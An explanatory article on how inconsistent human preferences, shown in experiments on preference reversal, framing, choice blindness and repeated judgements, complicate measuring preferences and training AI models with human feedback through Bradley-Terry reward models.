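# Inconsistent human preferences and the evaluation of AI against human judgement

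## What a consistent preference is and how preferences are measured

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, and some philosophers use them to say what makes a life go well. AI developers collect them in bulk to train and grade models. All of these uses are easier if preferences are consistent, meaning roughly that a person ranks the same options the same way however and whenever someone asks. Psychologists and economists have long doubted that people's preferences are consistent. This doubt matters for AI because a model trained on inconsistent answers has no way to determine which are reliable.

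Suppose a patient tells an AI system that she started a blood-pressure tablet a month ago and now has a dry cough, and asks whether to stop taking the tablet. The system produces two answers. Answer A tells her kindly that coughs are going round and that she has nothing to worry about. Answer B tells her, in a flatter tone, that a dry cough is a known side effect of one common class of blood-pressure drugs, that she should not stop on her own, and that her doctor can switch her to another. An annotator, a person whom the developer pays to compare outputs, clicks on A, and the developer records that A ranked above B. The annotator may have liked A's tone, believed it was medically right, or been tired and clicked the answer on the left. To infer a preference from her click, the developer has to make assumptions about how preferences behave and how clicks measure them.

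### The consistency conditions

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either ranks one above the other or regards them as equally good. People may fail to meet this requirement when the options have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a survey of the philosophical literature, describes someone who cannot say which would be worse, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She has no ranking of the two, which is different from regarding them as equally bad. More thought resolves some cases like this, but others may never be resolved. The missing ranking often does not matter, since a person who knows which of five options she likes best does not need to rank the other four. But an annotator who is given only two buttons has to press one even if she has no ranking, and the record does not show whether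 she had one.

Transitivity requires that whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A person can break it without doing anything silly. Take three answers to the patient that differ a little in accuracy, clarity and warmth, and an annotator who notices a difference only when it reaches two points:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
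| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Between X and Y she notices only the accuracy, and prefers X. Between Y and Z she notices only the clarity, and prefers Y. Between Z and X she notices only the warmth, and prefers Z. Her preferences run in a circle. (The structure is that of an example by Schumm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells with boxes of Christmas ornaments.)

A cycle leaves no best option, because whichever answer the developer picks, she prefers another one to it. In the formal terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the set of options that nothing else beats is empty. No scoring system can represent her preferences either, because a score u would have to satisfy u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X), which would make u(X) greater than itself. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call transitivity necessary and essentially sufficient for putting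 options on a scale where the higher number marks the preferred option. Anyone who ranks AI outputs by a single number therefore relies on transitivity.

The usual argument that a rational person should avoid cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She owns X. A dealer sells her Z for X and 10 cents, then Y for Z and 10 cents, then X for Y and 10 cents. She has her old stamp back and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument assumes both that stamps and money combine into packages she can compare, and that, however much she has already paid, some further sum is still worth paying for the next swap. A collector who sees what is happening and stops paying avoids further losses without changing her preferences.

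Some intransitive preferences look reasonable. A coffee drinker might be offered a row of 1,000 cups, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she may be indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her preferences violate transitivity of indifference, which many economic models assume along with transitivity of strict preference.

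Invariance requires that a preference not change with the wording, order or method used to elicit it. An annotator who chooses A when A is on the left and B when B is on the left violates invariance. Tversky and Kahneman regard transitivity as open to question but invariance as essential. They sensibly treat two descriptions as the same problem if the person choosing would, on reflection, say they are the same.

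The words "on reflection" matter because some apparent reversals are not real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes it when there is also an orange. Erna is being polite, and taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two, so her choices are consistent even though the orange seems irrelevant to whether she prefers an apple to nothing. Before calling a person inconsistent, a researcher has to decide which features of a situation are part of the option, and can't do this from the data alone.

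### Five ways to measure a preference

Choice is the measure of preference with the longest tradition in economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. The simplest rule is that a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she picks X from a set that also contains Y. This rule assumes that she knew her options and had true beliefs about their consequences. If the annotator clicks on A because she thinks that coughs really are going round, her click combines a preference for accuracy with a mistake about medicine, but the record shows only a vote for the worse advice. Choices also can't reveal preferences between options that nobody gets to choose between, such as winning or losing a lottery.

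A price also measures how much someone prefers one option to another. One could ask the patient how much she would pay to get advice like B instead of advice like A. This assumes that money and the thing being valued belong on one scale, which people dispute for environmental damage and might well dispute for health. Comparing prices across people also assumes that a given sum means as much to one person as to another, but a poor patient may bid low because she has little money, even if she values the advice highly.

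*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers train language models after their initial training on text, contrasts ratings, which score one item at a time, with rankings, which compare items directly. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's accompanying course gives an example in which an annotator rates a sentence about Paris as the capital of France 4 out of 5, and in a separate task picks the fuller of two answers about Paris. The 4 is meaningful only if it stands for the same thing across items, days and annotators. Averaging ratings also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A scale with equal steps is called an interval scale. Temperature in Celsius is an example, because the difference between 41 °C and 43 °C is the same as the difference between 27 °C and 29 °C. A scale that records only order is called an ordinal scale,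 and an annotator's private sense of "good" may not provide anything more than order.

Statements are answers to a direct question, such as what kind of medical advice a person would like to get. They can cover anything, including options that no one could sell or test. Measuring preferences this way assumes that the person has a view, knows what it is and reports it honestly. Survey researchers worry that some answers are non-attitudes, given by people who have no view on the question, and some psychologists think people construct many of their preferences while answering.

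The fifth measure, reported experience, is the patient's own account afterwards of how it went. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, values, and frames*, distinguish an outcome's value to someone deciding about it from its value to someone living through it, and the two can differ. This method assumes that people can recall their feelings and rate them on a scale, and that feelings are what the measurer wants to measure. A patient reassured by answer A may report an excellent week despite still having a cough.

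When two of these methods rank the same options differently, either invariance has failed or the methods measure different things. It is hard to tell which, because researchers can observe a preference only by using some method.

### Repeatable and right

A measure is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated on the same thing, and valid to the degree that it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose a clinic measures the medical accuracy of AI answers by counting their words. The count is perfectly reliable, since it is the same every time, whoever does the counting. But it is almost useless as a measure of accuracy, because a long answer can be entirely wrong. Human judgement can also be reliable without being valid. If a panel always picks the warmer answer, its consistency is no evidence that the warmer answer is sounder. Poor reliability does limit validity,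 though. If a doctor scores the same answer 3 out of 10 on Monday and 8 on Thursday, at most one of those scores can be right.

Judgements can contain two kinds of error: noise, which is unwanted variation among judgements of the same case, and bias, which is error that goes in the same direction on average. Suppose answer B deserves a 6 for accuracy. If five doctors give it 4, 8, 5, 7 and 6, their scores are noisy but unbiased, because they average 6. If all five give it a 4 because its flat tone puts them off, the scores have no noise but are biased downwards by two points.

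More judgements help with noise only. If each judgement has bias b and an independent random error with standard deviation s (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), the expected squared error of the average of n judgements is

b² + s²/n

With b = 1 and s = 2, a single judgement has an expected squared error of 5, the average of four judgements has 2, and the average of a hundred has 1.04. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 1. Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008), a blog post on work by four economists, describes the benefit of averaging: when similar people make noisy, error-prone decisions, their aggregate behaviour can reflect their interests even though the individual decisions do not. This depends on the errors being independent, because averaging would not remove a dislike of flat answers that the judges shared.

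### From comparisons to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses annotators' choices between answers to change a model's behaviour. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then have annotators compare pairs of its outputs, and use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single score predicting how much people will like the answer. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This last step relies on the reward model's predictions of annotators' preferences, without further input from the annotators. RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers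 also train on the result of the check.

The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If A, the kind answer, has a score of 2 and B, the accurate one, has a score of 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(-1) is about 0.37, the probability that an annotator picks A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Under the model, A would get about 73 clicks in a hundred comparisons. Adding ten to both scores would not change the probability, which depends only on their difference. To fit the reward model, developers start from the observed clicks and look for the scores that make them most probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In this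 example, it is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

The formula assumes that every output has one stable score and that departures from the scores are random. Its predicted preferences are therefore always transitive. If a third answer C scores one point below B, the formula predicts that annotators pick A over C 88 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone has compared the two. It cannot represent a cycle. Suppose annotators prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each in 70 per cent of comparisons. The formula fits these results best by giving all three the same score and predicting 50 per cent for every pair, as it would if annotators had no preference among them.

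The fitted scores also don't distinguish disagreement between people from randomness in each person's choices. If seven annotators in ten always prefer A and the other three always prefer B, the fitted gap between the scores is about 0.85. The gap is the same if each of the ten picks A seven times out of ten. A bias that annotators share is not counted as error. If they lean towards warmth, warmer responses get higher scores, and the last step of RLHF trains the language model to be warmer.

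Lambert's lecture traces the justification for using a single score to a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. The theorem shows that one utility function can represent preferences if they are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions on gambles. Lambert says that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. That is a strong claim, and how badly each condition fails is an empirical question. The textbook, however, calls the formula itself a useful approximation that often works well.

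### What people choose, what is good for them, and what is correct

Even if an annotator's preferences are perfectly consistent, they may not reflect her actual interests. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They expect the two to differ most when the choice is passive or complex, the person has little experience with it, someone is marketing to her, or the costs and benefits fall at different times. At least two of these conditions apply to a patient with a new drug and an unexplained cough. Laibson (2010), a co-author of that paper, illustrates the distinction with American workplace pensions. Far more employees join when the employer enrols them by default than when they have to sign up. Both enrolment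 rates measure what people did, but which one reflects what they should do is a separate question, and Laibson argues that equating what people do with what they should do is a philosophical position.

Philosophers disagree about what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views: welfare consists in material conditions such as food and healthcare, in getting what one wishes for, or in a state of mind such as happiness. Only the second defines welfare by preferences, and most of its defenders replace actual wishes with those a person would have if she were calm, fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. On that version, the patient's interests favour B, since she would presumably want to know about the side effect. But according to the encyclopedia, there is no easy way to find out what anyone's informed preferences are, and *a defence of informed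 preference satisfaction theories of welfare* lists the infeasibility of reconstructing them among the existing objections it aims to answer.

Objective quality is how good an outcome is by a standard that someone can check without asking whether people like it. Whether an answer is correct, for example, does not depend on what anyone wants, informed or not. Some blood-pressure drugs cause a dry cough, whichever answer annotators choose. Their choices can only be indirect evidence of objective quality. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct, just better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

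A correct answer is not always good for the patient either. An accurate survival estimate can harm someone who has asked not to hear it, and sound advice does little for a patient whose dislike of its tone stops them from following it. An annotator's choice of response is an even less direct measure of what is good for the patient, because the annotator is not the patient.

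## Choice experiments: the same options, different answers

The most direct way to test whether a person's preferences are consistent is to measure the same preference by two methods. Psychologists have mostly done this with small gambles, which have only a few features, all of which the experimenter controls.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets such as this one:

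| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | gain of $3.95 |
| $-bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | gain of $3.94 |

The P-bet (P for probability) offers a high chance of a modest win, and the $-bet offers a low chance of a large one. On average, they pay almost exactly the same.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the P-bet should ask more for it. The students picked the P-bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they put a higher price on the $-bet. Economists call this pattern preference reversal. When the students picked the $-bet, they put a higher price on the P-bet in only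 6 per cent of cases.

Careless answers would not be so lopsided. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked this by assuming that each student had one true preference and sometimes slipped when reporting it, at one rate in choosing and another in pricing. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the P-bet, the observed proportions determine p(1 - p), which came out at 0.295. But p(1 - p) can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. The model comes closest to the data at that value of p, where it predicts that the two kinds of mismatch are equally common.

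Asking for a buying price instead of a selling price also changed the results. In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. Reversals fell to about half of the P-bet choices, and the opposite mismatch rose to 27 per cent of the $-bet choices. Sellers in the first experiment had priced the $-bets $3.56 above their average payoff, while buyers in the second priced them 4 cents below it.

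In a third experiment, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. The experimenter explained the pricing rules at length, reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to change their minds. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once. The experimenter then interviewed 11 participants and tried to persuade them to change their inconsistent answers, if necessary with a money pump. He would sell a man the $-bet at the man's own price, swap it for the P-bet the man preferred, and buy the P-bet back at the lower price the man had put on it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change anything. One participant said his valuation of the $-bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

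Economists had reason to suspect the methods, since most of these choices had been imaginary. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) expected reversals to disappear, or at least become much rarer, under stronger incentives and stricter controls. Among other explanations, they tested whether reversals occurred because the experimenters had been psychologists, whom participants might suspect of tricking them. Reversals persisted, and were even more common among participants with money at stake. Later theoretical work has questioned the measure behind that comparison, but Collins and James (2015) describe the phenomenon as robust to all of Grether and Plott's variations. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found reversals outside student samples, among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, both on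 bets that lost money on average and on bets that made it.

### Three explanations of the reversal

People who reverse may have intransitive preferences. Suppose a woman prefers the $-bet to a sure $5, the sure $5 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. She will price the $-bet above $5 and the P-bet below $5, then choose the P-bet, and all three answers will match her preferences.

Lichtenstein and Slovic instead blamed the procedure. They thought that someone who has to name a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the odds, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs, the more the $-bet's prize exceeded the P-bet's, the more students priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this gap was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (-0.03).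 Possible losses affected choices but not prices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, likewise concluded that payoffs count for more in pricing than in choosing. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes*, tracked participants' eyes and found that people looked more at probabilities while choosing and more at amounts while bidding.

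It is also possible that people don't have exact preferences. Someone unsure what a 25 per cent chance of £50 is worth can name quite a high figure without seeming foolish, whereas nobody sensible would ask more than £12 for an 80 per cent chance of £12. And randomness can look like a systematic pattern. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, give the example of 100 people who are equally likely to choose either bet. Offered a certain sure sum, each takes the $-bet over the money with probability 0.27 and the P-bet over the money with probability 0.07. The chance that one of them makes the cycle behind the usual reversal ($-bet over money, money over P-bet, P-bet over $-bet) is

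0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 0.126

and the chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73 ≈ 0.026. An experimenter would see about 12 or 13 cycles in one direction and two or three in the other, and might wrongly conclude that these people have intransitive preferences.

Loomes and Pogrebna therefore asked each question several times. In their second experiment, 184 people at the University of Warwick chose eight times between a $-bet, which had a 25 per cent chance of £50, and a P-bet, which had an 80 per cent chance of £12. They also chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times for each sum, with other questions in between. From these choices the researchers estimated how much each bet was worth to a person, which they took to be the sum at which the person was as likely to choose the money as the bet. The same people also stated a value for each bet four times, using a slider.

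The explanations predict different results. If people's preferences were intransitive, the reversal would appear even in the values inferred from choices. If they were merely imprecise, taking the middle of each person's repeated answers would remove most of it from both sets of values. If the procedure was to blame, the reversal would appear in the stated values only, which is close to what happened:

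| How the value was obtained | Mean value of $-bet | Mean value of P-bet | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from repeated choices | £6.55 | £8.18 | 12 | 1 |
| Stated directly | £18.32 | £8.87 | 117 | 1 |

Eighty-five people, nearly half the sample, chose the P-bet all eight times but valued the $-bet at more than £12, which is more than the P-bet could pay. The few reversals that remain with the inferred values are still more often in the usual direction, so a few people may have intransitive preferences.

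People who stated a high value for one $-bet tended to do so for another (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the values they stated for a $-bet were barely related to the values inferred from their own choices about the same bet (0.17). Stated values evidently measure something reliably, but not what people would choose. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which is the true preference.

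How people arrive at a stated price is still unclear. According to salience theory, large contrasts between payoffs attract attention. Someone who prices a bet by itself compares it with having nothing, so a large prize stands out and they state a higher price. If that is right, showing a second bet on the screen should reduce reversals. Economists tested this in two preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Showing the second bet did not make reversals rarer, either online or in a laboratory with an eye tracker. The laboratory participants glanced at the second bet about twice per valuation, and each glance was associated with a slightly lower price for the $-bet, but the effect was too small to change the rate of reversals. Researchers have since tested language models for preference reversal.

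### Changing only the words

Naming a price and making a choice are different tasks, but framing experiments keep the task the same and change the description. In the best-known one, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the sure programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In that group, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

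The two versions may not be equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers take it to mean at least 200. Others may take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. For someone who reads both sentences this way, the sure programme is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so switching choices is consistent.

One test is to describe the sure option in full, as 200 people saved and 400 not saved. In most earlier studies this made the framing effect disappear, but those studies were usually small. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, found that some of the effect remained, though only 97 of their participants saw the complete descriptions. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment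 with 1,697 American adults. Each answered four questions about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, with the outcomes worded either as gains throughout or as losses throughout.

| Descriptions | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Complete | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Worded to widen the gap | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| Worded to reverse the gap | 62.0% | 20.7% |

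The last two rows show how much the choice of details matters. To widen the gap, the gain wording mentioned only the people the sure option would save and the chance that the gamble would save nobody. The loss wording mentioned only the people who would die under the sure option and the chance that nobody would die under the gamble. Swapping which details each wording left out reversed the effect.

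With complete descriptions, the gap was about 10 percentage points instead of 24, so missing information explains more than half of the standard effect in this sample. DeKay's best explanation for the rest is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less extreme than "no people will be saved", even when the average outcomes are equal. Because different people saw the two wordings, the gap doesn't identify any individual as inconsistent, but it suggests that at least a tenth of the choices would have gone the other way under the other wording. Unlike in 1981, most people chose the sure option under both standard wordings.

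Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, takes framing effects as evidence that the processes behind human judgement are adaptive, rather than as simple proof of irrationality. A speaker who mentions survivors instead of deaths may be implying something by that choice, and listeners are often right to infer it. Also, if a person hasn't ranked a sure 200 survivors against the gamble, a change in wording can't reverse their preference, because they don't have one.

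### Choosing and rejecting

In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that people answered differently depending on whether he asked them to choose an option or to reject one. In one scenario, participants decided a custody case between an unremarkable parent and a parent with more pronounced strengths and weaknesses, such as a very close relationship with the child and a lot of work-related travel. Of those asked who should get custody, 64 per cent named the second parent, as did 55 per cent of those asked who should be denied it. If the two questions were equivalent, those figures would add up to about 100. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when choosing and for weaknesses when rejecting.

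This result has replicated much less well than preference reversal. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, retested one of Shafir's eight scenarios and did not find the effect. Another team then ran a preregistered replication of all eight. Two gave results similar to the originals, four showed no effect and two showed the opposite effect. Shafir and his colleague Nathan Cheek replied that the explanation applies only if participants see the intended strengths and weaknesses as such, and that the old scenarios no longer met this condition. They rewrote one scenario, tested the new wording first, and then found the effect. The replicators answered that people tend to raise such objections only when a replication fails. Their group had reproduced more than 60 per cent of the classic findings it had tried, mostly with the original materials, and they asked Shafir and Cheek to release the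 unpublished studies they had mentioned.

Shafir and Cheek's objection is reasonable, and their new result suggests that the effect can occur. But one successful scenario, rewritten for the purpose, is weak evidence for a general rule. A manager deciding whether to ask her staff to pick the best applicant or rule out the worst could not predict from these studies whether the wording would change their choice, or in which direction.

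### Do people prefer in circles?

Amos Tversky set out to produce intransitive choices in 1969. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step along the series improved the odds by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. He showed the odds as shaded slices of a circle, which made the difference between neighbouring gambles hard to see, so he expected people to choose the larger prize. The difference between the two ends of the series was obvious, and there he expected them to choose the better odds. The annotator who notices only differences of two points has circular preferences for much the same reason.

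Tversky tested 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most prone to such cycles, and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight preferred the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles in the series, but the better odds when comparing the first and last. Because people don't always repeat their choices, he used weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also picks X over Z at least half the time. Most of the eight violated it.

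Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that such violations don't show that anyone has intransitive preferences. Imagine a man who on a third of days ranks three options X, Y, Z, on another third Y, Z, X, and on the rest Z, X, Y. On any given day his preferences are transitive. Over many days, though, he picks X over Y two-thirds of the time, Y over Z two-thirds of the time and Z over X two-thirds of the time, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. A person who switches between transitive rankings in this way must still satisfy

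P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) - P(X over Z) ≤ 1

This man just meets the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 - 1/3 = 1. Someone with the same cycle of choices who makes each one 70 per cent of the time fails it, since 0.7 + 0.7 - 0.3 = 1.1. When Regenwetter and his colleagues applied conditions of this kind to Tversky's data and to other studies that had set out to find intransitive choices, they found much of the data compatible with transitive preferences.

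Loomes and Pogrebna also found that few of their participants, 7 to 10 per cent, violated weak stochastic transitivity. There is therefore no strong evidence that many people have cyclic preferences. But the 2011 test is lenient, because a person passes it even if his ranking changes every day. A developer who wants to give each AI output a single score still has a problem, because the Bradley-Terry formula can't rank this person's three options any better than it can rank a true cycle.

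### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues tested whether people notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for one they rejected. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many explained why they had chosen a face that they had rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only that face had. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

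The experiment is good evidence that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice. It is much weaker evidence about whether the choice was stable. The researchers did not ask participants to choose again from the same pairs without a trick, and they might well have picked the same face the next day. Participants may also miss a swap because they poorly remember an unfamiliar face seen for a few seconds, or because they trust the experimenter to hand over the right card. Little depended on the choice, either. Annotators routinely make quick, low-stakes comparisons of this sort, and researchers have since tried similar swaps on them.

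### Constructed or discovered?

Paul Slovic concluded from decades of such experiments, including his own, that people often construct their preferences while answering. The question brings some considerations to mind, and the answer depends on them. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated this with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On Slovic's account, people reporting their preferences often resemble the third umpire.

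Constructed answers need not be arbitrary. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants stated very similar values for similar bets, so if they were constructing the values, they used a fairly stable method. People can also have some preferences before anyone asks. Almost everyone prefers £12 to £6, however the question is put. Constructing an answer matters most when the options are unfamiliar or involve a difficult trade-off.

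Charles Plott, who had tried to eliminate preference reversal in 1979, offered a different interpretation in the 1990s. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable preferences but don't know them well at first. Their early answers are impulsive, and they work out what they want through practice, incentives and feedback. If Plott is right, inconsistencies should fade with experience.

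In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) studied bets in markets as well as in ordinary pricing tasks and, according to Collins and James, made reversals less common. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as expected from random error.

But practice alone does not seem to prevent reversals. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants answered well over a hundred questions about similar bets, without learning the results as they went along, and still reversed in large numbers. The casino patrons reversed too, though they presumably had plenty of gambling experience. Feedback seems to matter more. A trader who sees a $-bet sell for £7 and lowers her own price from £18 may have discovered what the bet was worth to her all along, or she may have copied the market. Telling these apart would require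 a measure of her original preference that didn't depend on how she was asked, and the experiments have not provided one.

Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis offers limited reassurance about decisions that people make rarely or whose results they never learn. Few people get to practise choosing a cancer treatment. An annotator who picks the wrong medical answer usually doesn't find out.

### From the laboratory to other choices

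A laboratory experiment can show what causes an inconsistency. When the bets stay the same and only the question changes, the change of question must cause any systematic difference in the answers. How often people are inconsistent outside the laboratory is much harder to tell from such experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs of bets to produce reversals, matching the average payoffs and making the prizes very unequal. Even so, the number of reversals varied between pairs in their second experiment, and 40 of 66 students reversed on the most effective pair. Far fewer would have reversed if one bet had been plainly better than the other. The 83 per cent in their first experiment therefore does not estimate how often people contradict themselves when they shop or vote.

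Inconsistency may also do less harm outside the laboratory. Lichtenstein and Slovic point out that rough pricing methods save effort and may give results not much worse than careful ones, provided that nobody has set out to exploit them. This condition matters because a seller who can either ask for a bid or offer a choice has an incentive to use whichever earns more.

Some real decisions depend on the kind of stated value that did badly at Warwick. Governments may use surveys of what people would pay for safety or a cleaner environment to decide which projects to fund. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that this could favour projects that the same citizens would not choose. Asking everyone hundreds of questions is impractical, so one alternative they consider is to ask each person just once whether they would choose the good or a given sum of money. Varying the sum between people gives an estimate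 for the group, though not for any individual, and requires a large sample. AI developers face a similar choice between asking annotators to rate answers one at a time and asking them to compare answers in pairs. The gambling experiments are a reason to check whether both methods rank the answers in the same order, but they can't show whether they do, because an AI answer has no dollar prize for an annotator to start from.

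When people give two conflicting answers, it is also not obvious which one to act on. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying risky choices that people could improve: finding a specific misunderstanding, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether they behave the same way in a related task where that behaviour is objectively a mistake. The methods gave different results for which choices were improvable and which attitudes to risk were legitimate.

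## Repeated judgements: the same case judged twice

Answers can also change when the question stays the same. Researchers study this by asking the same person again after days or years, or by giving one case to several people whose job is to judge such cases. With either method they can measure noise without knowing the right answer.

### Appetite for risk

Psychologists and economists measure willingness to take risks in three main ways. They ask people to describe themselves, ask how often they do risky things such as smoking, or set them a task such as choosing between lotteries. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled surveys that used such measures on the same people more than once, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents.

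Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that is not random error. Estimated reliability averaged 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reported frequency and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, so about three quarters of the variation in task scores was random error. For reported frequency, reliability ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

Reliability can be low even when people are fairly consistent. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025) explain in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* that reliability is the variance of people's true scores divided by the total variance. If nearly everyone has the same appetite for risk, the true scores hardly vary, and even modest errors make reliability low. A task can also give a steady group average while ranking the group's members badly.

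The measures agreed poorly with one another too. The average correlation between two of them was 0.17. Two self-descriptions correlated at 0.41 on average, but measures of different kinds correlated at only about 0.1 or less. Some of this is due to noise, which hides agreement. The standard correction, which Zhu and colleagues set out, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For a self-description and a task that correlate at 0.1, this gives

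0.1/√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.26

On this rough estimate, even error-free versions of the two measures would share only about 7 per cent of their variance. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed. The measures therefore probably capture different things. For example, reports of dangerous driving depend partly on having a car, and a lottery task may partly test arithmetic. People may still have a general appetite for risk that all these methods measure badly. But an adviser whose questionnaire rates a client as cautious has little reason to expect the client to choose the safer lottery.

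### Who should get the kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each description listed eight features, including the patient's number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. The analysis covered 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks.

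For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often a person departed from their own more common answer. The average ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score only about 34 to 38 per cent on this measure, because whichever side came up more often would count as the usual answer. On the hardest pairs, participants departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

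Answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less stable when the features conflicted, and among people who weighed more features or took longer. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes in answers are not just random noise. But the link with difficulty is weak evidence for that, because a small random error can flip a close decision but not an easy one.

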